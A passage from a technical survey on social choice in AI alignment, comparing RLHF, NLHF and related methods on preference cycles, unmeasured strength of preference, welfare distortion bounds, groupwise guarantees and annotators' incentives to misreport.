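Defenders can reply that any majority-following rule has this feature and that the KL penalty softens it. But the penalty keeps the trained model close to the reference model, whose outputs may have little to do with what the minority wants. A better defense is that, under certain assumptions about how people choose, NLHF has the best possible worst-case guarantee on average utility among methods that use only anonymous comparisons.

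### Random answers and extra cost

Randomizing also means sometimes giving a response most people would replace. In the 45/35/20 profile, for example, the lottery produces C 30% of the time. But a majority would also replace any fixed choice in a cycle, while no replacement for the lottery gets more than 50% of the vote on average. This is a good argument for randomizing when the options are matters of taste or opinion. On a factual question, developers should find out which answer is correct instead of holding a vote.

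Comparing pairs also takes more computation than scoring responses. A reward model needs 16 evaluations to score 16 responses, while comparing every pair takes 120. Swamy and colleagues point out that a preference model needs at least two responses per prompt to compute any reward. Training is also harder to control. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that looking for an equilibrium requires careful, conservative updates. Nash-MD limits the extra computation by using only the current policy and the reference model as opponents.

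### Whether real preferences contain cycles

The case for accepting these drawbacks is weaker if cycles are rare. A method that follows majorities would still differ from reward training, as the 60/40 profile shows, but it would need no lottery because a developer could look for the Condorcet winner.

Much of the evidence for preference cycles comes from data that researchers built to contain them. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), for example, took responses rated on several criteria and used a different criterion for each comparison, so that A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Results on such data show that a model can learn a cycle, but not that people's preferences form one.

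On Chatbot Arena, users vote between two models' responses. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other model in its selection from an early Arena dataset, making GPT-4 the Condorcet winner, but that votes among three weaker models violated transitivity. Because these votes compare whole models across many prompts, they can't show whether people's preferences about responses to a single prompt form a cycle.

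Near-ties can also create false cycles. In the summarization results of Munos and colleagues, the RLHF policy beat plain self-play with 51.1% of the votes, and self-play beat a policy based on averaged parameters with 51.2%, which in turn beat the RLHF policy with 51.0%. All three margins are within sampling error.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested language models' own choices for strong stochastic transitivity, a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. It requires that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C by at least the larger of those two margins. The paper found inconsistencies in the models' choices that sampling noise couldn't explain. The 60/40 profile has no cycle but fails this test, since everyone prefers B to C but only 60% prefer A to C. Failing the test is evidence against fitting a single score, but it doesn't show that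 a policy needs to randomize.

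## What comparisons hide about strength of preference, and how much welfare that can cost

Comparisons don't record how strongly people feel, so they don't always determine which response has the higher average utility. The table gives two sets of utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, that both fit the rankings in the 60/40 example. A is the full answer, B is the answer with warnings and C is the refusal.

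| Who has more at stake between A and B | The 60%: A, B, C | The 40%: A, B, C | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The minority | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| The majority | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.9, 1, 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.46 |

If people always pick the response they value more, both sets of utilities produce the same comparisons. So in both cases reward training picks B, and NLHF, which trains a policy to win pairwise votes, picks A. Each method gets the higher average utility in one case, but in the other its average is about a third or more below the best available.

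### Whether one person's utility can be compared with another's

These averages treat a gain of 0.1 for one person as equal to a gain of 0.1 for another. In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation can show that two people's gains are equal. He later illustrated the point with a story about a Brahmin who told a British official that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins disagreed with the Brahmin but could think of no test that would prove him wrong. On this view, counting everyone's satisfaction equally is an ethical premise rather than a scientific finding.

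In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding utilities. Suppose each person's preferences over gambles follow the standard axioms of expected utility, and so do the collective preferences. Suppose also that the collective is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Harsanyi proved that collective utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

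$$W = \sum_i w_i u_i + \text{constant}.$$

The indifference condition makes collective utility depend only on individual utilities. If a coin toss decides between two gambles, each person's utility is the average of their utilities from the two gambles, and collective utility must average in the same way. Only a linear function of individual utilities preserves these averages.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites this theorem to justify average utility as the goal of AI training. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights $w_i$, because multiplying one person's utilities by ten and dividing that person's weight by ten leaves the weighted sum unchanged. Harsanyi thought people could compare utilities by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes. Amartya Sen objected that numbers derived from choices among gambles need not measure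 well-being at all.

Sen also worked out what each assumption about comparability permits. The table describes each assumption by the changes to people's utility numbers that leave the usable information the same. Every $b$ is positive.

| What can be compared | Changes that make no difference | What this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only the order of each person's options | Any increasing change, separate for each person | Arrow's impossibility applies |
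| Gaps within one person's utilities | $a_i + b_i u_i$ | Arrow's impossibility still applies |
| Levels across people | The same increasing change for everyone | Identifying who is worst off |
| Gaps across people | $a_i + b\,u_i$ | Adding up gains and losses |
| Levels and gaps across people | $a + b\,u_i$ | Both of these |

To escape Arrow's theorem, a developer therefore needs an exchange rate between people's utilities as well as a measure of how strongly each person feels. A rough rate is often enough. Sen pointed out that we can judge Rome's burning a net loss, despite Nero's delight, without knowing exactly how Nero's pleasure compares with each Roman's suffering. Similarly, in the 60/40 example, the strengths of preference that comparisons leave out matter more than the exact exchange rate. When the minority has more at stake, B has the higher total unless one unit of the minority's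 utility is worth less than 0.15 units of the majority's. When the majority has more at stake, A has the higher total unless a minority unit is worth more than 13.5 majority units.

### The exchange rate inside the Bradley–Terry model

Real people don't always pick the response they value more, and their inconsistency carries some information about strength. Suppose person $i$'s own choices follow the Bradley–Terry model:

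$$P_i(y \succ z) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(u_i(y)-u_i(z))\big).$$

Here $\beta$ measures how reliably people pick the response they value more, whereas in earlier formulas it was the weight of the KL penalty. With $\beta = 5$, annotators choose A over B 38% of the time when the minority has more at stake and 74% of the time when the majority does, so the two populations no longer produce the same comparison data.

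This information depends on an assumption about $\beta$, because one person's choices reveal only the product of $\beta$ and the utility gap. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) makes this point for a similar model, in which multiplying all utilities by some number and dividing the evaluators' accuracy by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. Using one $\beta$ for everyone therefore defines people's utility gaps as equal whenever they choose with equal consistency.

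Suppose Ann picks A over B 90% of the time and Ben picks B over A 70% of the time. With $\beta = 1$ for both, Ann's utility gap is 2.20 and Ben's is 0.85, so A has the higher total utility. But if Ben was distracted and his $\beta$ is a third of Ann's, his gap is 2.54 and B has the higher total. We can't tell from their choices alone whether Ben was distracted or cares less than Ann.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let the noise scale vary with information about the annotator, such as age or gender. The standard model is the special case where every scale equals 1. They interpret the scale as rationality or expertise and assume that everyone shares one underlying reward. But the same equation would hold if the annotators were equally careful and some cared more. A developer who wants to add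 utilities has to choose between these interpretations on other grounds.

### Why more single comparisons don't solve the problem

Even if everyone has the same known $\beta$, one comparison per person may not reveal which response has the higher average utility. Suppose $\beta = 5$, 19.9% of people value response X at 1 and response Y at 0, and the other 80.1% value X at 0 and Y at 0.1. The first group picks X 99% of the time and the second picks it 38% of the time, so X wins 50% of comparisons overall, even though its average utility is 0.199 and Y's is 0.080.

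Swapping the names X and Y gives another population with the same 50/50 data but the opposite welfare ranking. A population in which nobody cared either way would also produce 50/50 data. Collecting a million more single comparisons would only confirm the 50%, without showing which population produced it.

The cause is the shape of the logistic curve. A utility gap ten times as large moves the enthusiasts' choices only about four times as far from 50%, so the data understate their stake. Halpern and colleagues note that the same failure occurs whenever the link between utility and choice isn't a straight line. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) adds that a type of model can fit each individual's choices but not the population's. For example, an average of several logistic curves is generally not a logistic curve.

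*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) considers the possibility that a split also comes partly from people who have no preference but must pick a response anyway. If they pick at random, they pull the recorded shares toward 50% and make the others' preferences look weaker.

### Asking people for more

One remedy is to ask each person the same question several times. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how many answers a developer needs to rank options by average utility. If a person picks X in $W$ out of $d$ answers, one of their methods estimates that person's utility gap as

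$$\frac{1}{\beta}\big(H_W - H_{d-W}\big), \qquad H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k, \quad H_0 = 0,$$

and averages the estimates over people. With three answers, a 3–0 result counts 3.7 times as much as a 2–1 result. A plain count of net votes would make it three times as much, so the formula gives consistent people extra weight.

In the example with X and Y, two answers per person still aren't enough, because "X both times" is exactly as common as "Y both times". With three answers, 23.8% of people pick X every time and 19.3% pick Y every time, which is the first sign that X's supporters feel more strongly. In general, the number of answers each person must give grows with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in average utility that the ranking has to detect. Aiyer and Shao proved that no method can improve on this growth. Fitting each person's utilities within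 the allowed range and averaging them can require a number of answers proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, because cutting off estimates at the edge of the range biases them.

The proof treats repeated answers as independent. A person who sees the same two responses three times will probably remember their first choice and repeat it, which would make a weak preference look strong. Existing data also contain few repeats. Aiyer and Shao report that an early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three votes each on average.

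*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) reaches a more optimistic result by assuming that each person's utility is linear in a response's features and that each person's list of feature weights has length one. One comparison per person is then enough to maximize average utility. If the feature differences point in uniformly random directions, each vote moves the average toward that voter's weights, by the same amount for every voter. Two comparisons per person reveal the whole distribution of preferences, which a developer needs for goals such as protecting the worst-off. These results are consistent with the example of X and Y, which the fixed length rules out by assuming that nobody cares more overall than anybody else.

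Another option is to ask people to pick the best of three responses. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) assumes that utilities across the population follow a joint normal distribution. Once the overall scale is fixed, four unknown numbers describe the differences in utility among three responses, but pairwise votes supply only three vote shares. Those shares can't show, for example, whether people who like one response also tend to like another. Best-of-three questions supply two more shares, but they still measure choices, so how to weigh one person's utility against another's remains an assumption.

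Response times are easier to collect. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary and then chooses. A larger utility gap between the options makes the evidence build up faster. If two people always pick the same response but one takes 2 seconds on average and the other 10, the model implies that the faster person's preference is about five times as strong. The paper proves that times and choices together can recover a population's average preference without identifying anyone. Standard training datasets don't yet record response times, and when responses are long, a slow reader could look indifferent. The method also assumes that everyone has the same boundary, which again fixes how one person's strength of preference compares with another's.

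Developers can also ask for ratings, but people use rating scales differently. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this by fitting a separate line for each rater $j$:

$$\text{rating} = a_j \times \text{reward model's score} + b_j.$$

Because many raters give only a few ratings, the method moves each rater's slope and offset toward the population average. The rater's own estimate gets the weight $\tau^2/(\tau^2 + V_j)$, where $\tau^2$ is the variation between raters and $V_j$ is the uncertainty about rater $j$. For 1,394 participants in PRISM, this lowered the typical error in predicting a held-out rating by 8.58%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale. Part of the gain remained when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores, so that part came only from learning which raters tend to rate high or low.

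The correction left accuracy on pairs of responses unchanged at 68.3%, because a line with a positive slope doesn't reorder responses. In another test, with reward models trained to judge coherence, the correction made predictions worse for two of three Llama-family models. Better predictions also don't settle whose ratings should count for more. A rater who gives mostly 5s and 95s may have intense preferences or just like extreme numbers, and rescaling everyone's ratings to the same range assumes the latter.

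### Counting votes instead of fitting probabilities

Aouad and colleagues keep one comparison per person and change the loss function. They start with a population in which 70% of people gain 1 unit from an option and 30% lose $M$ units. If $M$ is 10, people lose 2.3 units on average, but they choose the option 51% of the time and standard training favors it.

They also derived how standard training weights people when the reward is linear and the feature differences between responses are normally distributed. If $\theta$ is a person's list of feature weights, the fitted weights point in the direction of

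$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(\theta)\,\theta\big],$$

where $w(\theta)$ is the average variance of that person's choices. Consistent choosers have low variance and so get less weight. Aouad and colleagues conclude that training ignores the people who care most. The formula implies something milder. As preferences grow stronger, $w(\theta)$ falls in inverse proportion, so a person's influence levels off but doesn't vanish, much as a voter has one vote however strongly they feel.

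Their sign estimator fits scores whose order contradicts as few individual choices as possible. If each response can have any score, this is the Kemeny rule. They proved that it recovers the order by average utility when people's deviations from the average are symmetric. In that case, any enthusiasts on one side of a pair have equally strong counterparts on the other, and the majority chooses the response with the higher average utility.

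A test of the sign estimator used GPT-4o-mini to play 200 personas based on survey answers from real people. With standard training, the fitted reward disagreed with the personas' average preference on about 12% of pairs. The sign estimator reduced this to 8%, even though the personas' preferences weren't exactly symmetric. The test calculated each persona's utilities from its choice probabilities, which assumes that all personas share the same noise scale.

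The symmetry assumption excludes cases where a minority has much more at stake. In the 70/30 population, the sign estimator also picks the harmful option, because 51% of choices favor it. It would do no better than standard training in Siththaranjan and colleagues' Pell Grant example.

### How much welfare a method can lose

If no method can always find the best response, the next question is how far short it can fall. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this by distortion. Write $W(\pi)$ for the average utility of policy $\pi$ and $\pi_f$ for the policy that method $f$ produces from unlimited single comparisons. Then

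$$\text{distortion}(f) = \sup \frac{\max_\pi W(\pi)}{W(\pi_f)},$$

where the supremum is over all populations whose utilities lie between 0 and 1. A distortion of 2 means that the method always delivers at least half the best possible average.

When people always choose the response they value more, the Borda count has infinite distortion. Gölz and colleagues showed that Bradley–Terry noise makes it finite. Their proof encloses the logistic curve between straight lines. The curve is steepest at zero, with slope $\beta/4$, and flattens as the gap grows. Write $c = \sigma(\beta) - \tfrac12$ for its rise between a gap of 0 and a gap of 1. For any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

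$$\sigma\big(\beta(u-v)\big) - \tfrac12 \;\leq\; \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,u - c\,v.$$

If $u$ is larger, the left side is at most $\tfrac{\beta}{4}(u-v)$, and replacing $\tfrac{\beta}{4}$ with the smaller number $c$ in front of $v$ only raises the bound. If $v$ is larger, the left side is at most $-c(v-u)$, and the same kind of replacement in front of $u$ gives the result. Averaging over people turns this into a statement about vote shares and welfare:

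$$p(x \succ y) - \tfrac12 \;\leq\; \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,W(x) - c\,W(y).$$

The bound for NLHF follows in one step. Its policy gets at least half the vote on average against any rival, including the policy $\pi^*$ with the highest average utility. The left side is therefore at least zero, and

$$\frac{W(\pi^*)}{W(\pi_{\text{NLHF}})} \;\leq\; \frac{\beta/4}{c} \;=\; \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}} \;=:\; D.$$

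The Borda count needs two steps. Its winner $b$ has a Borda score of at least one half, so the average utility of a randomly sampled rival, $\bar W$, is at most $D\,W(b)$. The winner's score is also at least as high as that of the best response $x^*$. Applying the inequality to both scores gives

$$c\,W(x^*) \;\leq\; \tfrac{\beta}{4}W(b) + \big(\tfrac{\beta}{4}-c\big)\bar W .$$

Dividing by $c$ and substituting the limit on $\bar W$ gives $W(x^*) \leq D^2\,W(b)$. Without a KL limit, RLHF always produces the Borda winner, so this bound also applies to RLHF.

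| $\beta$ | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Worst case for NLHF, $D$ | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit, $D^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees are best when people choose least reliably. With $\beta = 1$ the curve is nearly straight, so vote shares track average utility closely. With $\beta = 10$ most choices are almost certain, so a strong preference looks much like a moderate one.

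No method given only one comparison per person can guarantee better than $D$ when there are many responses. The proof takes the population of 19.9% enthusiasts and 80.1% others and replaces Y with a large number of responses that the 80.1% value at 0.1 and the enthusiasts at 0. Every pair then splits 50/50, so the comparisons can't identify X, and a method will almost always deliver an average of 0.080 when 0.199 was available, a ratio of 2.48. Lowering the 0.1 toward zero, and adjusting the group sizes to keep the votes even, brings the ratio to 2.53. NLHF is therefore optimal by this measure. The Borda count is not optimal, because its distortion is at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, which is twice that of NLHF.

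### When the policy must stay close to the reference model

Gölz and colleagues also required the policy to stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model and compared it with the best policy within the same limit. The proof for NLHF is unchanged, because $\pi^*$ is still one of the policies that the NLHF policy must at least tie with. The bound also holds for training with a KL penalty. RLHF does much worse, and its distortion can grow exponentially in $\beta$.

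Their construction has three responses. With $\beta = 10$, suppose 0.02% of people value response $b$ at 1 and the other two at 0. Everyone else values $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.1 and $b$ at 0. The developer samples $c$ 50,000 times as often as $a$ or $b$, so almost all comparisons involve $c$. Both $a$ and $b$ nearly always lose to $c$, but $b$ loses slightly less often because of the few people who value it, so it gets a higher score than $a$. Now suppose the reference model almost never produces $c$, and the KL limit lets the policy shift freely between $a$ and $b$ but not reach $c$. RLHF chooses $b$, with an average utility of 0.0002, when $a$ would have given 0.1. The ratio is 500, compared with a worst case of 5 for NLHF.

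Direct votes would have favored $a$ over $b$ by 73% to 27%, but they were too rare to affect the fit. If the developer also chooses which responses to pair, instead of sampling each independently, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited even for a fixed $\beta$.

This case depends on a huge mismatch between the responses people compared and those the reference model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues examine this mismatch for RLHF with limits on the size of rewards, and they call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in the subtitle. Developers often collect comparisons on responses from the model they are about to train, which makes a ratio like 50,000 to 1 unlikely at the start of training.

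### Worst cases and typical cases

A worst-case bound doesn't show which method does better for a particular population. In the 60/40 example, if people choose without error, NLHF falls short of the best average by a factor of 1.57 when the minority has more at stake, and RLHF falls short by a factor of 2.09 when the majority does. Choosing between the methods on welfare grounds would require evidence about which situation is more common.

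The ratio also depends on where zero lies on the utility scale. Adding 1 to everyone's utilities changes no choice and no difference in welfare, but it reduces the ratio in the example with X from 2.48 to 1.11. Distortion therefore requires a meaningful zero as well as comparable gaps, while Sen's conditions for adding gains and losses don't require the zero. Losing 60% of the average utility is serious if zero means "useless", but the same vote shares imply a much smaller percentage loss if even the worst response is quite helpful.

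### A guarantee for each group

Average welfare can also be high when some people do badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. Suppose half of users value X at 1 and Y at 0, and the other half value them the other way around. Any policy that treats all users the same averages 0.5, but one that takes each user's group into account can average 1.

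Giving each group its own NLHF policy doesn't work when groups overlap, since a user who is both young and an expert can receive only one response. The GLHF method keeps a distribution over responses for each group and gives each user a weighted mix of the distributions for their groups. After each comparison, it raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's in the distribution of every group that includes the user. It also gives more weight to groups whose distributions would have beaten the current mix.

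With enough data, the average utility in every group is at least $1/D$ of what the best single policy for that group would give. The data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of the population. The guarantee improves when a group's members agree. Apart from sampling error, a group's shortfall is at most $(D-1)R$, where $R$ is members' average loss from receiving the group's best single policy instead of their own favorites. If they all share a favorite that the KL limit allows, $R$ is zero.

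Brodkey and colleagues tested this on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They treated the ratings as utilities and generated one comparison per person for training. They then measured welfare on people left out of the training data, using six groups: everyone together, and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The table shows the highest distortion in any group, averaged over repeated runs.

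| Method | Worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 |
| Untrained policy that serves each coffee equally often | 1.12 |
| GLHF with only one group, everyone | 1.25 |
| NLHF | 1.28 |

NLHF did worse by this measure than serving coffees at random. NLHF raised average welfare for the whole population but lowered it for several groups. Random choice did well partly because each of the four coffees was popular with some people. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played people with different backgrounds and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue, two of them false. The untrained policy scored 1.74, NLHF 1.36 and GLHF 1.07.

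The simulated tasters in the main coffee test always chose the coffee they had rated higher, which makes the theoretical bound infinite. With noisier choices at $\beta = 4$, the bound is 2.07, and GLHF's measured worst-group distortion was 1.09. Real losses can therefore be far smaller than the bound allows, at least with four options and moderate disagreement. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment, partly after looking at a reserved sample of the ratings, so GLHF's advantage over NLHF may be smaller for groups chosen in advance. The test also took each rating at face value, so a person who used the whole scale counted for more than one who rated every coffee near the middle.

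## Models of people who misreport to steer the trained model

Every method described above assumes that annotators answer honestly. In the 60/40 example, however, the majority can gain by lying. Its members rank A (the full answer) over B (the answer with warnings) over C (the refusal), and reward training picks B when they answer honestly. If they instead choose C over B whenever the two are compared, as if they ranked A over C over B, training picks A.

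| Reports | A's Borda score | B's | C's | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | B |
| The 60% report A over C over B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | A |
| The 40% also lie, reporting C over B over A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | C |

The lie gives the majority its favorite, A, as long as more than a third of the majority, or 20% of all annotators, misreport. If the minority expects the lie, it can block A, its least favorite, by ranking the refusal, C, first. C then wins, even though every annotator prefers B to C. Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out this incentive to misreport when they connected RLHF to the Borda count.

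### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if a rule picks a single winner from people's rankings and at least three responses can win, it is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship.

Changing the voting rule therefore changes which lies help the people who tell them. A maximal lottery picks A in the 60/40 profile, and neither group can get a better result by lying. In the 45/35/20 profile, it gives A a probability of 60%, B 10% and C 30%. If the 35% who rank B over C over A report C over B over A, then C beats both rivals with 55% of the vote and wins outright. Those annotators benefit if their utility for C is more than a seventh of the way from their utility for A to their utility for B.

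Gibbard later extended the theorem to rules that use chance. Any strategyproof rule of this kind is a random mixture of simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one person's ranking or always picks between the same two responses. One example is a rule that draws an annotator at random and adopts that person's favorite response. Annotators have no reason to lie under this rule, because their rankings matter only if they are drawn.

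In the 60/40 profile, this random dictatorship chooses A 60% of the time and B 40%. Under the two sets of utilities compared earlier, it achieves 78% and 79% of the highest available average utility. It does much worse when everyone has a different favorite but the same good second choice, because only first choices can win.

### What one dishonest annotator can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies how these incentives affect training. In the paper's model, each of $k$ annotators values responses by applying personal weights to a known list of features, and answers comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise. A dishonest annotator answers as someone with different weights would. The developer wants the policy with the highest average utility.

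Their simplest example has two annotators. Response $a$ has features (½, ½) and response $b$ has features (¾, 0). The first annotator cares only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and the second only about the second, with weights (0, 1). If both are honest, $a$ wins with a total utility of 1 against 0.75. The first annotator gets 0.5 from $a$ but would get 0.75 from $b$. That annotator can make $b$ win by answering as though the second feature were bad, with weights (1, −1), which lowers the reported total for $a$ to 0.5.

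A single liar can do far more damage than this. Suppose ten annotators each get a utility of about 1 from $a$ and nothing from $b$, while an eleventh gets 0.01 from $b$ and nothing from $a$. Response $b$ has a feature nobody cares about. If the method accepts weights ten times as large as those of the ten honest annotators, the eleventh can make $b$ win by claiming to like that feature enormously. Total utility then falls from about 10 to 0.01.

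The second result concerns a method that estimates each annotator's weights separately and then adds them up. It treats consistency as strength of preference, so an annotator can claim a very strong preference by always answering consistently. In ordinary pooled training, each answer counts as one vote, so one person has less room to exaggerate.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also showed that, with $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare in the worst case. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method that always settles on one response must either let one annotator, the dictator, decide or ignore all but two responses. Suppose there are ten annotators and the dictator's favorite is worth 1 to the dictator and almost nothing to the other nine. Another response is worth nearly 1 to the dictator and 1 to everyone else. The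 dictator's choice gives a total of about 1 when nearly 10 was available. If the method ignores all but two responses, those two may be worth almost nothing to anyone.

Their argument is less complete for methods that use chance. Gibbard's extension requires honesty to be the best choice for every set of utilities that fits a person's ranking, but the proof establishes this for only one set per ranking. A method that responds to strength of preference might not be subject to the limit. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* notes that nobody has fully characterized the strategyproof methods of that kind.

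### The pessimistic median

To get around the limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and replace the average with a median. If three annotators put weights of 1, 2 and 9 on caution, the average is 4 and the median is 2. The third annotator can raise the average to 301 by reporting 900, but the median stays at 2. The first annotator wants less caution but can only move the median up.

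Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Fit a separate list of weights to each annotator's comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the set of weights that the data can't rule out.
3. Take the median, one feature at a time, for every combination of weights from these sets.
4. Score each policy by the worst of these medians, and choose the policy with the best score.

The pessimism in the last step guards against policies that look good only because the data about them are thin.

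Taking the median for each feature doesn't by itself prevent strategic misreporting. For the same responses $a$ and $b$, honest reports from three annotators with weights (1, 0.4), (0.5, 1) and (0.2, 0) have medians (0.5, 0.4), which give $a$ a score of 0.45 and $b$ 0.375. The first annotator prefers $b$, by 0.75 to 0.70. If that annotator reports 0 instead of 0.4 for the second feature, the feature's median falls to 0 and $b$ wins.

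The algorithm therefore has to assume that the average features of the available policies form a hyperrectangle, a box with any number of dimensions. This means the developer can turn each feature up or down without affecting the others. The best policy then sets a feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. Annotators in effect vote yes or no on each feature separately, and with only two outcomes, an annotator can't gain by voting falsely. Real features are rarely this independent. For example, more detail usually makes an answer longer, and a refusal can't also be informative.

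Estimation errors leave a small incentive to lie even inside the box. With high probability, annotator $i$ can gain at most

$$c\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons per annotator, $d$ is the number of features, $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails, and $c$ is a constant. The factor $\kappa_i$ is large if the comparisons say little about some of the policies that training could produce.

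Kleine Buening and colleagues also state that the algorithm approaches the best average utility as the numbers of annotators and comparisons increase. Their proof assumes that the median of many people's weights approaches the average, which is false for lopsided populations. In the Pell Grant example, seeing the information benefits students on average but makes the median student worse off, no matter how many students take part. The algorithm would therefore leave the information out, as standard training does.

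*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* also relies on separate two-way votes. It treats a model's use as a series of choices between two options and counts which option each person prefers in each choice, ignoring how strongly they feel. Its general description of strategyproof methods explains why this works. Such a method is equivalent to offering each participant a menu of achievable behaviors, which depends only on other people's reports, and giving them their favorite. Because a lie can't add anything to the menu, it can only lead to a worse choice from it.

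### Charging people for their influence

Payments can make honest reporting each participant's best strategy without giving up welfare. The standard scheme, named VCG after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, picks the option with the highest total reported value and charges each participant for the loss their participation causes the others.

Suppose three hospitals will share one model and must choose between versions X and Y.

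| Hospital | Value of X | Value of Y | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | $50,000 | $0 | $0 |
| East | $0 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| West | $0 | $40,000 | $20,000 |

Y wins by $70,000 to $50,000. Without East, X would have won by $50,000 to $40,000, so East's presence costs the other two $10,000, and East pays that amount. If North claimed that X was worth $80,000, it would get X but pay $70,000 for something it values at $50,000. East can't lower its bill by understating how much it values Y, because the bill depends only on what the others report.

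The scheme doesn't stop hospitals from lying together. If East and West each claim that Y is worth $60,000, Y would still win if one of them dropped out, so neither pays anything. The scheme also measures value in money, which gives more influence to participants who can easily spare it.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a company that fine-tunes one model for several groups. Each group $i$ reports its size $w_i$ and a reward model. The company trains the model to maximize the groups' total expected reward, weighted by size, minus a penalty $D$ for moving away from the initial model. Without payments, a group can nearly always gain by lying. If it places some positive value on every response but likes some more than others, it gains by understating the value of its least favorite response, whatever the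 other groups report.

Let $v_j(\theta)$ be the expected reward of a member of group $j$ from model $\theta$, and let $\theta^*$ be the model that the company actually trains. Group $i$ pays

$$p_i = \max_\theta S_{-i}(\theta) - S_{-i}(\theta^*), \qquad S_{-i}(\theta) = \sum_{j\neq i} w_j v_j(\theta) - D(\theta).$$

This is the VCG payment with the training penalty included. Under it, a group does best by reporting both its size and its preferences honestly, and an honest group never ends up worse off than with no model and no payment. For common penalties such as KL divergence, any other payment rule that ensures honesty differs from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. If measurement errors shift each reward by up to $\epsilon$, a group can gain at most $2w_i\epsilon$ by misreporting its reward model.

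The first term requires training another model without group $i$, so ten groups would mean ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest either using checkpoints saved during the main run, which requires no extra training but weakens the guarantee, or stopping the extra runs early, which can produce negative payments. The formula also needs an objective that adds up the groups' rewards, so it doesn't cover methods that maximize the welfare of the worst-off group.

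They tested the scheme with versions of Llama 2 7B. One test had two groups, one that wanted harmless answers and one that wanted humor. Without payments, a group did better by overstating its size or exaggerating its difference from the other group. With payments, honesty was best in every case. The researchers programmed the lies themselves, and they chose each winning model from a fixed set of blends. The theory already guarantees that honesty is best when the choice is limited to such a set.

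*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proves that suitable charges can make honesty optimal for individual annotators. Developers pay annotators, so charging them is less natural than charging hospitals for a shared service, but the paper suggests that public agencies could impose the charges as taxes or companies could impose them as negative payments.

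### Weighting annotators by their record

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, avoid money by adjusting each annotator's influence over time. In each round, annotator $i$ reports a probability $\hat p_{ij}$ that the first response in pair $j$ is better. The developer trains on the weighted average, releases the model and later observes which response customers prefer, recorded as $o_j = 1$ or 0. With $m$ pairs in a round, the annotator's weight then changes to

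$$w_i^{\text{new}} = w_i\Big(1 - \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat p_{ij} - o_j)^2\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ controls how quickly errors reduce influence. Squared error rewards honest probabilities. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects an error of 0.21 from reporting 70%, and 0.30 from exaggerating to 100%. Over $T$ rounds, the method's total error exceeds that of the best single annotator by an amount that grows only with $\sqrt{T}$. With equal weights, the excess can grow in proportion to $T$.

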